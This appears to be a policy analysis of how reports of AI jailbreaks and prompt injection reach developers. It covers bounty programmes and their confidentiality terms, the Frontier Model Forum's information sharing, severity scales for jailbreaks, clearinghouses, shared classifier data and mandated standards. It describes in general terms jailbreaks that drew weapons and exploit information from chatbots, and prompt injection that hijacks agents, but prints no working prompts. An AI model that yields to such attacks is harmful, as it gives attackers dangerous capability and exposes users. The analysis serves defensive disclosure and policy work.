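Anthropic's and OpenAI's products have also failed other tests. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. All four chatbots refused at first, but later gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. A company that copied the best safeguards on FAR.AI's leaderboard might therefore copy some of their weaknesses too.

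## How does a report of a flaw reach other developers today?

FAR.AI built its attacks mostly from public techniques, which any company could have looked up. But when someone discovers a new jailbreak, companies depend on that person to warn them.

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to answer questions about biological weapons. Posting it online would alert all five companies at once, but attackers could use it until each company had a fix. For ordinary software, the usual solution is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells everyone affected and publishes the flaw after an agreed time for fixing it. With a jailbreak, the researcher's options depend on the company and the subject.

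| Company | Where a jailbreak report can go | Reward | Limits on telling others |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A private programme for biology, by application | $50,000 | A confidentiality agreement covers everything |
| Anthropic | An invitation-only programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Up to $25,000 in 2025 | The researcher needs Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic | An open programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 | None | The researcher agrees a publication date with Anthropic but may tell other affected companies |
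| Anthropic | An email address for any jailbreak | None offered | Unclear |
| Google | Feedback buttons in its products | None | No agreement to sign |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | None offered | No agreement to sign |
| Meta | No route that mentions jailbreaks | None | Not applicable |

### Paid programmes and their confidentiality terms

Companies began paying for jailbreaks only recently. In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, though Anthropic was about to test one, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024).

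In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of the programme's biology questions without triggering moderation. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing, doubled the reward and added GPT-5.6. Researchers have to apply, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement, which under the April terms covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025), an earlier programme for ChatGPT Agent, had the same terms.

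Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that got past a new version of its classifiers. A similar programme for Claude Opus 4 followed in May 2025. Anthropic also began accepting reports from people who had seen universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media and other public sites.

If OpenAI accepts the researcher first, neither company's NDA clearly allows the researcher to then send the same jailbreak to Anthropic, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in their August 2026 essay. They quote Anthropic's terms as forbidding participants to reveal even fixed jailbreaks without the company's consent. The researcher could ask OpenAI for permission, or contact the other companies before signing anything. But someone who has already signed and wants to avoid legal trouble may tell nobody else. The restriction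 matters most for jailbreaks that also work on other companies' models, since those companies need to know about them.

Anthropic treats ordinary security flaws differently. In the May 2026 policy for its public bug bounty, it promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws in other organisations' services. It also asks them not to tell any third party about a flaw in Anthropic's own systems until the company agrees in writing. It may be unclear to a researcher which rule applies when the same flaw affects both Anthropic and another organisation.

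That programme doesn't pay for jailbreaks, but its policy gives an email address for reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to safely report a jailbreak for biological or other weapons. But it isn't clear whether the policy's promises, such as a reply within three working days, apply to jailbreaks reported by email.

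### Anthropic's open programme for cybersecurity

The researcher would be freer to share the jailbreak if it concerned hacking instead of biology. Anthropic opened a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 when it redeployed the model after the US export controls. Anyone can submit one without signing an NDA, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Researchers may publish their findings at a time agreed with Anthropic, and they are explicitly free to report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

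But the other companies may have no suitable channel for receiving it. OpenAI's paid jailbreak programme covers only biology. Its public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March, excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps" (OpenAI, 2026). A researcher whose jailbreak works on both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 could therefore report it to Anthropic through an official programme, but OpenAI might accept it only as an exception.

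Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic's cybersecurity programme is more open because of pressure from the US government, not because cybersecurity jailbreaks are less dangerous. Pressure may well have played a part, but biology reports could also be kept more secret because they may contain instructions for making a weapon, and a disease can't be patched like software.

The programme's other weakness is that it doesn't pay for reports. Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid ways to report jailbreaks, someone might sell one on a black market instead.

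### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google has a separate reward programme for flaws in its AI products, with a standard top payment of $20,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported in October 2025 that the programme excluded jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues. Google wants people to report jailbreaks through its products' feedback features, according to the company, quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

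Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these features and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and mark it as unsafe, but can't explain how the jailbreak works. Google doesn't confirm that it received the report. Google also has a form for reporting illegal content, but the form warns that Google may take no action. An engineer who saw only one bad answer would have trouble reconstructing a jailbreak that works on hundreds of requests. Google could learn that something went wrong but not what to fix, and would have little to pass on to another company.

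Meta's exclusion is less explicit than Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest. On its scope page, Meta asks for reports of "integral privacy or security issues" in its language models, such as ways to extract training data. The page doesn't mention jailbreaks, but a prompt that produces weapons advice without exposing anyone's data doesn't seem to qualify. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, described Meta's scope similarly and reported that Google excluded jailbreaks.

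Even if Meta accepted the report, the researcher might have to wait before warning anyone else. Meta's *Terms & conditions* require researchers to give the company reasonable time to investigate and limit a problem before they publish it or share it "with others". The terms list no exception for other companies with the same flaw.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has an email address for reporting jailbreaks. In a security contact file valid until June 2026, the company asked people to email reports of jailbreaks and prompt injection to its safety team. Its paid programme handles ordinary security flaws.

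Barton-Cooper used this address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that he received only an automated response. He therefore had no way of knowing whether to expect a fix or when it would be safe to publish. Someone may still have read the report, and one case can't show how the company usually treats such emails.

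A prompt injection flaw would be easier to report. OpenAI accepts attacks that hijack a user's agent at least half the time. Google doesn't reward prompt injection as such, but it does reward reports of some consequences, including data theft and changes to a victim's account, according to SecurityWeek. However, as Comment and Control showed, a company can pay for a report without publishing a CVE number or an advisory that would alert other developers.

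### Are the restrictions justified?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree with the companies that publishing a powerful jailbreak before it is fixed is dangerous, but they object to secrecy that continues after the fix. Under the older customs of software security, researchers usually kept a flaw secret for a few months and could still tell other affected organisations privately. The current NDAs have no time limit.

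When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it follows something closer to the older custom. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy sets timelines for disclosure, which the company may extend when a patch is unusually hard to deploy or affects unusually many systems. But its programme for weapons jailbreaks sets no comparable date after which outside researchers may publish.

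A fixed deadline is harder to justify for a jailbreak that works on several models, though. If OpenAI fixes it in three weeks and SpaceXAI never replies, publishing the prompt after three months would still expose SpaceXAI's model. Publishing only a general description of the technique would carry less risk and could still help other developers look for the weakness, but attackers could learn from it too.

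Google considers a reward programme the wrong format for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work. Making a model resistant to jailbreaks in general may require such work, but a report could still help Google block one technique in the meantime, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.

Cost is a stronger argument against paying for every jailbreak. FAR.AI spent an average of $278 to find each universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A $25,000 reward would be about 90 times that amount, so Google might have received hundreds of claims for slight variations on known techniques. A company can limit the expense by paying only for the first success, as OpenAI did in April, or by paying once for all flaws with the same cause. It could also accept reports without paying for them.

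Each company also decides how serious a jailbreak is. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the criteria are often secret, and a finding that one developer puts in its highest category may hardly interest another. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to rate successful attacks as minor. Anthropic and several other companies have drafted a public severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, but there is no shared scale for biology.

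Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in the issue, because Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Their complaints about slow or missing replies come largely from their own experience, and the companies' side isn't public. The main complaint about confidentiality is easier to verify, because OpenAI publishes the scope of its NDA.

Researchers who want to avoid an NDA also risk violating a company's usage rules when they test its model for harmful answers. The legal protection that companies offer may not apply if a programme excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its bug bounty policy, but that policy excludes jailbreaks. Meta's similar promise covers only research that follows Meta's terms.

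### An independent bounty programme

The researcher could also go to 0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla. Under its October 2026 terms, it buys reports about widely used models, whichever company made them (0DIN, 2026). Most of its jailbreak rewards are likely to be $5,000 or less, at most a tenth of what OpenAI offers for a universal biology jailbreak.

The researcher first sends a summary and a list of affected models, and 0DIN answers within three working days with a likely price. If the researcher goes ahead, 0DIN spends about two weeks checking the full report. Once both sides have signed a contract, 0DIN sends an overview to the affected company's public security contact. The company can then ask for the details.

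This saves the researcher from dealing with each company separately, but the companies don't have to respond. 0DIN looks for contact details in the same kind of file that xAI used to direct jailbreak reports to its safety team. A report about Grok might therefore go to the address from which Barton-Cooper received an automated response.

The contract also requires the researcher to keep the details secret until 0DIN publishes them. For flaws in applications, 0DIN gives a company that responds up to 120 days to fix them. For flaws in models, 0DIN waits until it decides that the problem no longer materially affects mainstream models. Waiting protects people who use models from companies that are slow to fix flaws, but one such company could delay publication indefinitely.

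0DIN's rules also allow for rediscovery. If two people report the same flaw of at least medium severity within seven days, they share the reward. For low-severity flaws, the second person gets half the normal amount and the third gets a fifth. The number of shared rewards could give a rough rediscovery rate for jailbreaks, like those researchers calculated for Chrome and Firefox. Anthropic, by contrast, pays only the first person to report an ordinary security flaw, and Google (2023) excluded flaws it already knew about. Anthropic's and Google's rules are normal for bounty programmes, but they give people less reason to report a flaw that someone else may already have found.

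### Sharing between companies

A company that receives a report can warn other developers itself. The main organised channel for this is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The Forum had a mandate to set up information-sharing when it launched in July 2023, but its members did not sign an agreement to share information until March 2025.

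By then, the Frontier Model Forum had already alerted researchers at other member companies to several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement also allows members to share unpublished findings, but doesn't require them to.

It covers three kinds of information:

- Weaknesses in AI models, including jailbreaks and ways to corrupt training data.
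- Threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to steal or manipulate a model.
- Dangerous abilities, such as a model's capacity to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

The researcher's jailbreak would fall under the first heading. If Anthropic had received it, the company could have sent it to OpenAI and Google through the Forum, even if the researcher's agreement barred them from doing so. In its policy for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic explicitly reserves the right to share reports with third parties when that helps to fix a flaw.

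How much this helps depends on when Anthropic passes on the report. Suppose each company needs 18 days to block the technique, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If Anthropic shares the report immediately, the others can finish at about the same time, but if it waits until its own fix is ready, they remain exposed until day 36. During the last 18 days, someone who notices that Claude now blocks the technique could try it on other models.

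Members may discuss fixes, although fixes are not one of the three kinds of information. In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had shared improved safety procedures and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* adds that members had used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for requests that could have harmless or dangerous purposes.

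The researcher can't rely on the Forum to reach SpaceXAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, which aren't members. CERT/CC had named all three among the companies affected by the jailbreaks it described in 2025. In February the Forum announced that it intended to try sharing with outside companies, starting with other developers of leading models, but in May it still described the exchange as a pilot among its six members.

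Membership also doesn't guarantee that a company will fix the flaws it learns about. Google had belonged to the agreement for 16 months when FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other members may never have sent Google the relevant techniques, but Google could have found most of them in public sources.

### What the Forum hasn't published

The Forum's public statements describe its rules in more detail than its results.

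| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Have members shared jailbreaks? | Yes, in collections |
| How many, and which companies supplied them? | Not published |
| How many were new to the companies that received them? | Not published |
| How long did it take to pass them on? | Not published |
| Did the information lead to fixes? | Yes, according to the Forum, but it describes none |

A "repository" could be a dozen new universal jailbreaks or thousands of prompts copied from Reddit. The new jailbreaks would be much more valuable, because the receiving companies couldn't have found them with a web search. Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum wrote in May 2026 that sharing had made members' models safer, but gave no example outsiders could check. The improvements could be as small as adding a few prompts to a test or as large as blocking an entire class of attack.

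Members have good reasons to keep the jailbreaks themselves secret, but an attacker would learn little from totals. Companies already publish totals for ordinary bug bounties. Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) reports that the company received nearly 10,000 submissions in 2024, rewarded almost 600 of them, and paid more than $2.3 million in total. Comparable figures from the Forum would show whether members use the agreement regularly or only occasionally.

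If a jailbreak stops working on Claude in May and on ChatGPT in June, outsiders can't tell from the timing alone whether Anthropic warned OpenAI through the Frontier Model Forum or OpenAI received its own report under an NDA.

### Trade secrets, competition law and liability

Companies also have commercial reasons to limit what they share. The examples Alder uses to train its classifier might show Birch where the classifier is weakest, or save Birch months of work. Alder might therefore send Birch a jailbreak but not the training data for the fix. To reduce this worry, the Forum lets members use the information they receive for safety and security work, such as testing models and improving safeguards, but not for marketing or general product development.

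Competition law also limits what developers can share, because it restricts agreements between rivals that could raise prices or keep better products off the market. Swapping jailbreaks is unlikely to do either, but a detailed discussion of a fix might reveal when a company plans to release its next model or which customers it serves. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with its members' lawyers and technical experts to define what they could exchange and set up legal protections. These concerns help explain why companies share through a formal system with narrow categories, rather than by having their engineers email each other.

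Companies may also worry that a written report will later become evidence against them. If a jailbreak helps someone commit an attack, the victims could use the report to argue that the developer knew of the danger and did too little. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that this could discourage developers from documenting risks at all. They suggest the same worry may be why some companies don't acknowledge jailbreak reports. As evidence that developers worry about liability, they point out that in April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm caused by advanced AI. OpenAI later withdrew its support.

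That evidence shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that any company ignored a report because of it. Liability concerns haven't stopped OpenAI from collecting jailbreak reports, since it is one of the two companies that pay for them. Not responding to a report wouldn't necessarily protect a company either, because the researcher keeps a copy and can testify about when they sent it.

Sharing creates the same problem for the company that receives the information, because once Alder has warned Birch, Birch can no longer argue that it didn't know. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange can create a duty to report to regulators, and it recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reporting. Its members would benefit, because they could discuss a flaw with one another without having to tell the government. A regulator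 might then not learn that several companies had the same flaw, even though all of them knew.

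## What would make fixes spread across the industry?

Developers that exchange jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum choose what to send and whether to act on what they receive. Researchers, companies and policy groups have proposed four ways to make fixes spread more reliably. Companies could rate jailbreaks on a common scale, so that they agree on which are urgent. A clearinghouse could notify every affected company at once. Companies could share the data they use to train safety classifiers. Governments or large customers could require a minimum level of protection.

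### The dispute over Fable 5

Much of the interest in a common scale comes from a dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected organisations only. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (CNAS, 2026), an analysis by a Washington think tank. Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and on June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

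The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic called it narrow and said it had received only verbal evidence, while the administration stressed that the report came from a highly credible partner. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then tested whether less capable models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and all eight models it tried on the exploit could produce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak gave access only to routine defensive work, which its classifiers blocked as a precaution. It still trained a new classifier to block the technique, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards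 and found them extraordinarily strong.

The fix may have made little difference to attackers. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. The classifier would matter more if the technique could also have unlocked something that only Fable 5 can do. Anthropic doesn't mention any change to OpenAI's model or to Kimi, so it's unclear whether they needed a fix too.

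### How the severity scales work

During the dispute, neither Anthropic nor the government could cite an agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak is. In July, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which has four axes. It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Axis | What it measures | When the score is high |
|---|---|---|
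| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | It greatly speeds up the work of experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One technique works on many of them |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | The model does most of the work |
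| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | It is already public, or very easy to find |

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A company can raise the level if the total understates the danger, for example because no quick fix exists, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is.

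Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component that a huge number of programs used. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum also proposed a rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria correspond to three of Anthropic's axes. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all belong to the Forum, so its system may have developed from the earlier draft.

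### Can a weakness in every model look minor?

To help decide what to fix first, a company can compare what a jailbreak lets people do with what they can already do using existing tools. This comparison is misleading if those tools include other companies' models with the same weakness.

Suppose five developers sell equally capable models that should all refuse to write a certain kind of attack code. No other tool can write it, but one jailbreak gets it from all five models. Engineers at each company note that attackers can already get the code from the other four models, so they score the capability gain as zero and the jailbreak as CJS-0. Each company is right that fixing only its own model wouldn't stop an attacker, but if all five fixed their models, nobody could get the code.

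Anthropic's draft is unclear about whether a jailbroken model counts as an existing tool. It mentions scanners, public exploit kits and "comparable publicly deployed resources", and the June announcement added weaker AI models. Anthropic also didn't specify whether the eight models in its Fable 5 tests needed a jailbreak. A low score would be right if they answered freely, because anyone could already get the information. But if they all needed the same jailbreak, the low score would hide a weakness they shared.

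If jailbroken models do count, the company with the weakest safeguards lowers the scores of jailbreaks on everyone else's models. FAR.AI could jailbreak Grok 4.5 cheaply in July, so a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to do only what a jailbroken Grok can do would look minor. A company could still choose to raise the level, but Anthropic's example reasons for doing so don't include a jailbreak also working on other companies' models.

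CNAS's proposed scale has a similar problem, because it also treats abilities that are already available as less severe. But CNAS would have a government office test every reported jailbreak on models across the industry, so the shared weakness would at least become known.

The bounty programme 0DIN takes the opposite approach. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the number of companies and models affected makes up 40% of the score. The range of subjects the jailbreak works on and the danger of the answers make up 30% each. With each part measured from 0 to 1, the formula is

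score = 10 × (0.4 × companies and models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × danger)

On 0DIN's scale, a jailbreak rated 0.5 for both subjects and danger would score 3.4 if it is rated 0.1 for companies and models, and 7.0 if it is rated 1. Working on every model can therefore double a jailbreak's score at 0DIN but reduce it to zero on Anthropic's scale.

Companies could avoid this by scoring the capability gain twice. The first score would compare the jailbreak with everything attackers can use now. The second would leave out every model that the same jailbreak works on. In the example, Alder's first score would be zero, but its second would be high, because no other tool can write the code. A large difference between the two would mean the companies need to fix the problem together.

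Even a well-designed score can mislead if people use it alone. Software companies have long rated flaws from 0 to 10 with a system called CVSS. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that a CVSS score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what an attacker could reach through it. It also notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing patch deadlines on these scores. The same jailbreak is more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a shop's chatbot, so deployers would have to adjust the developer's rating. Resilient Cyber would also prefer an independent organisation, such as the security nonprofit OWASP, to run the scale. The article's author helped found OWASP's scoring project for AI flaws.

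A shared scale keeps companies from using disagreement about what is urgent as an excuse for inaction, but it doesn't oblige them to act. Anthropic has promised to start work immediately on temporary protections against the most severe jailbreaks, but a competitor could accept the same rating and still not plan a fix.

### One report for every affected company

A clearinghouse would let a researcher report a jailbreak once instead of contacting each company. CERT/CC has been a clearinghouse for software since 1988. It receives reports, helps the affected companies prepare fixes during an embargo, and then publishes an advisory.

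Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar organisation for jailbreaks. It would check who is submitting a report, grade the jailbreak by a common standard with help from outside experts, and notify affected developers and governments at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the researcher publish and would pay them a bounty funded by the developers. It would also publish how many jailbreaks affected each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took, so outsiders could measure how fast fixes spread.

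Some of the tools for spreading fixes already exist. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a standard report that would include how often a prompt produces the bad answer. That figure would help a second company check whether its own model has the flaw, since failing to reproduce it once proves little. According to Myers's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, the team also hoped to pilot a coordination centre.

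On July 1, 2026, researchers released FLARE-AI, a free tool designed to send one report of an AI flaw to everyone who needs to see it. They had studied 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Their paper, *FLARE-AI*, found that the groups that receive reports rarely share them with one another. At its release, the tool could deliver reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

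FLARE-AI also connects to CERT/CC's system for coordinating fixes. CERT/CC's staff review each report and contact the affected companies if it is serious enough. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notes, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. A CVE number would be most useful for a prompt injection flaw in a product that customers have to update themselves, such as a coding agent.

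The main weakness of a clearinghouse is that companies can ignore it. CERT/CC's 2025 notice about two jailbreaks included no statement from six of the seven companies it listed. But ignoring a clearinghouse would be legally riskier than ignoring a researcher's email, because the clearinghouse would have an independent record of who received the report and when.

An embargo is also harder to manage with more companies. If each company has an 80% chance of finishing its fix within 90 days, independently of the others, the chance that all five finish is 33%. The clearinghouse could set a date for publishing a general description, without the working prompt, so that one slow company couldn't delay publication for everyone. Waiting may not help at all if people have downloaded the model, because the developer can't update their copies.

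Sharing a report with more companies also makes a leak more likely. If each company has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five companies and 18% with ten. The clearinghouse could reduce the risk by testing the jailbreak first and notifying only the companies whose models it breaks. It could also remove the dangerous answers, such as weapon instructions, from the report, since engineers only need to know how the jailbreak works. Even if the jailbreak is withheld from other companies, attackers may find it themselves.

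Competition law is a weaker objection here because companies would send reports to an independent organisation instead of discussing their products with one another. The Forum's members already exchange jailbreaks under rules designed to comply with that law.

People also disagree about who should run a clearinghouse. CNAS wants two US government bodies to do it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA). They would reproduce each jailbreak, try variants and test them on many companies' models, which few independent researchers can afford. But CNAS mainly describes sharing information within the US government. Developers would attend monthly meetings about the balance between attack and defence, but CNAS doesn't say that they would receive each report. A Chinese developer might also distrust a warning from the NSA, which exploits software flaws to gather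 intelligence.

Anthropic's promises after the Fable 5 dispute have the same gap. It agreed to notify the government about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them. This information won't help Anthropic's competitors unless officials pass it on.

### Sharing the data that trains classifiers

A company that learns about a jailbreak still has to build a defense against it. The *Rapid Response* method needs only a few examples of a new jailbreak, so a clearinghouse that sent those examples to every company would supply much of what they need. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the clearinghouse also host larger datasets, much as makers of self-driving cars share crash data.

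The most useful data would probably cover borderline requests, which take experts a long time to judge. For example, a question about how a virus spreads could come from a nurse or an attacker. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have already developed test data for such requests, and the Forum also hopes to widen access to some tools that are too sensitive to publish.

Test data and training data need to stay separate, however. If Birch trains its classifier on the requests the industry uses for testing, a good score won't show how the classifier handles new ones. The shared data would also be more useful if it recorded how dangerous each request was, not only whether Alder blocked it, because Birch could then choose a threshold that suits its own customers.

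Leaks are a bigger concern for this data than for reports of individual jailbreaks. Companies can block a leaked jailbreak, but a leaked collection of weapons questions with expert-checked answers would stay useful to attackers for years. Companies could therefore share the questions without the answers, or demonstrate a jailbreak with a mild request instead of a dangerous one. The strongest restrictions make sense for biology data. Cybersecurity data is often less sensitive, because attack code loses much of its value once people patch the flaw.

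### Would identical defences fail together?

If every company trained on the same data, their classifiers might all miss the same attacks. Whether that would be worse than having different defences depends on what the attacker wants.

| | Unrelated defences | Identical defences |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack works on at least one product | 41% | 10% |
| Chance that it works on all five | 0.001% | 10% |
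| Average number of products it works on | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one model that will answer. Identical defences protect against that person better than unrelated ones of the same quality, because an attack that fails on four products with unrelated defences may still work on the fifth.

Prompt injection is different because the users are the victims. An attacker who plants instructions on a popular website wants to reach as many people's assistants as possible. Identical defences wouldn't change the average number of products affected, but one text could work on all five. Users would then have no safe product to switch to while the companies worked on a fix.

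The table also depends on the assumption that identical defences are no easier to break than different ones. A shared classifier would attract more attackers, because anyone who got past it in one product could get past it in all of them. If a copy leaked, attackers could practise on it without any company noticing. So the comparison favours shared defences only if they are at least as good as the ones they replace. Even an imperfect shared classifier would probably be an improvement for a company that has none for cybersecurity.

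Companies can get most of the benefit without using identical classifiers. If they share examples but train their own systems, those systems will probably still differ somewhat, as Chang and colleagues' small models did. Each company can also add its own examples and combine the classifier with safeguards that work differently, such as monitoring the model's internal calculations.

### Making a minimum level of protection compulsory

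When a company knows about a weakness but chooses to work on something else, better information won't help. A compulsory standard would give the company a stronger reason to act. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* offers a possible starting point, since its Minimal Standard uses only defences that other leading developers already run.

A government department, bank or hospital chain could enforce a standard by refusing to buy any model that fails an independent test. A developer would then lose sales by delaying a fix. It might also give the better safeguards to its other customers, because running two versions costs more. But purchasing rules have no effect on a company that doesn't want the contract, and a developer could sell the government a protected version while leaving its public chatbot unchanged.

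*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI models within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require certain safeguards, as laboratory biosafety levels do, and independent examiners working inside the companies would check those safeguards. The proposal contrasts AI with weapons, which must pass safety reviews and independent testing before the military can use them. It states that the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring in commercial AI without equivalent rules.

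A law can't reasonably demand a model that nobody can jailbreak. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can block every adversarial prompt. A standard therefore has to specify how much effort an attack should take, or which known attacks must fail. If the list of attacks never changes, companies may train their models to recognise those attacks and little else. Examiners would need to add new attacks regularly and keep some of them secret.

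OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning their own standards body, which OpenAI announced in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modelled on a US organisation through which the financial industry regulates its own brokers. The three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

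Competition law is a bigger obstacle here than for a clearinghouse. Three large companies would write rules that smaller competitors might have to follow, and they could make those rules expensive to meet. The group also doesn't include SpaceXAI, whose model was the cheapest to break in FAR.AI's test. A voluntary body might therefore raise standards mostly among companies that already have good safeguards, unless customers or the law require others to join.

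Liability could give companies a reason to adopt a standard. A company can use its compliance in court as evidence that it took reasonable care, and its opponents can argue that it didn't if it ignored the standard. According to the US proposal, courts have more trouble deciding who is liable when no agreed standard exists.

### Do incident reports reach other developers?

The European Union, California and New York have each passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents.

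| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State authorities | 72 hours |

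None of these laws requires the authorities to pass a report on to other developers. California exempts the reports from its public records law, but from 2027 its emergency office must publish an anonymised annual summary. A summary could show that a type of failure is common, but it might appear a year after the first report and leave out the details an engineer would need.

Most jailbreaks wouldn't appear in these reports, because the EU's and California's definitions mostly cover incidents that have caused serious harm, or events such as the theft of a model. A jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone has used it in an attack usually won't qualify, although that is the best time to warn other companies.

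The laws may still spread good procedures. METR (2025) published a free template for a developer's safety framework, drawn mainly from the EU's code and partly from California's law. Any company can copy it, though METR doesn't consider it state of the art. Developers can use the template as a reminder to check for a problem, but they still have to find and fix it themselves.

Reporting duties would help other developers more if authorities could send them a short technical warning without naming the company. This would be especially valuable for failures in training and testing, because outside researchers can't discover these and report them to a clearinghouse. A warning from a regulator could prompt every developer to check its own tests, as OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to do. To address worries about liability, the law could bar the use of the warning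 as evidence against the company that reported the problem, while still letting people sue over any harm.

### Which mechanism suits which fix?

| Fix | Most suitable mechanism | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a model | A minimum standard with regular new attacks | Another company can't copy the result, but a test can show whether its own training worked |
| Safety classifier | Shared examples, with a clearinghouse to supply new ones | Each company can train its own classifier on the same examples |
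| Limit on tools and data | Clearinghouse advisories and purchasing rules | The rule is short and safe to publish, and a buyer can check whether a product follows it |
| Software patch | A clearinghouse that issues CVE numbers | Customers can look up the number and install the patch |
| Change to training or testing procedures | Incident reports that regulators pass on | Outsiders can't see the failure, so the warning has to come from the developer |

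A severity scale would help with the first four by showing which flaws to fix first, as long as companies don't give a jailbreak a lower score for also working on competitors' models.

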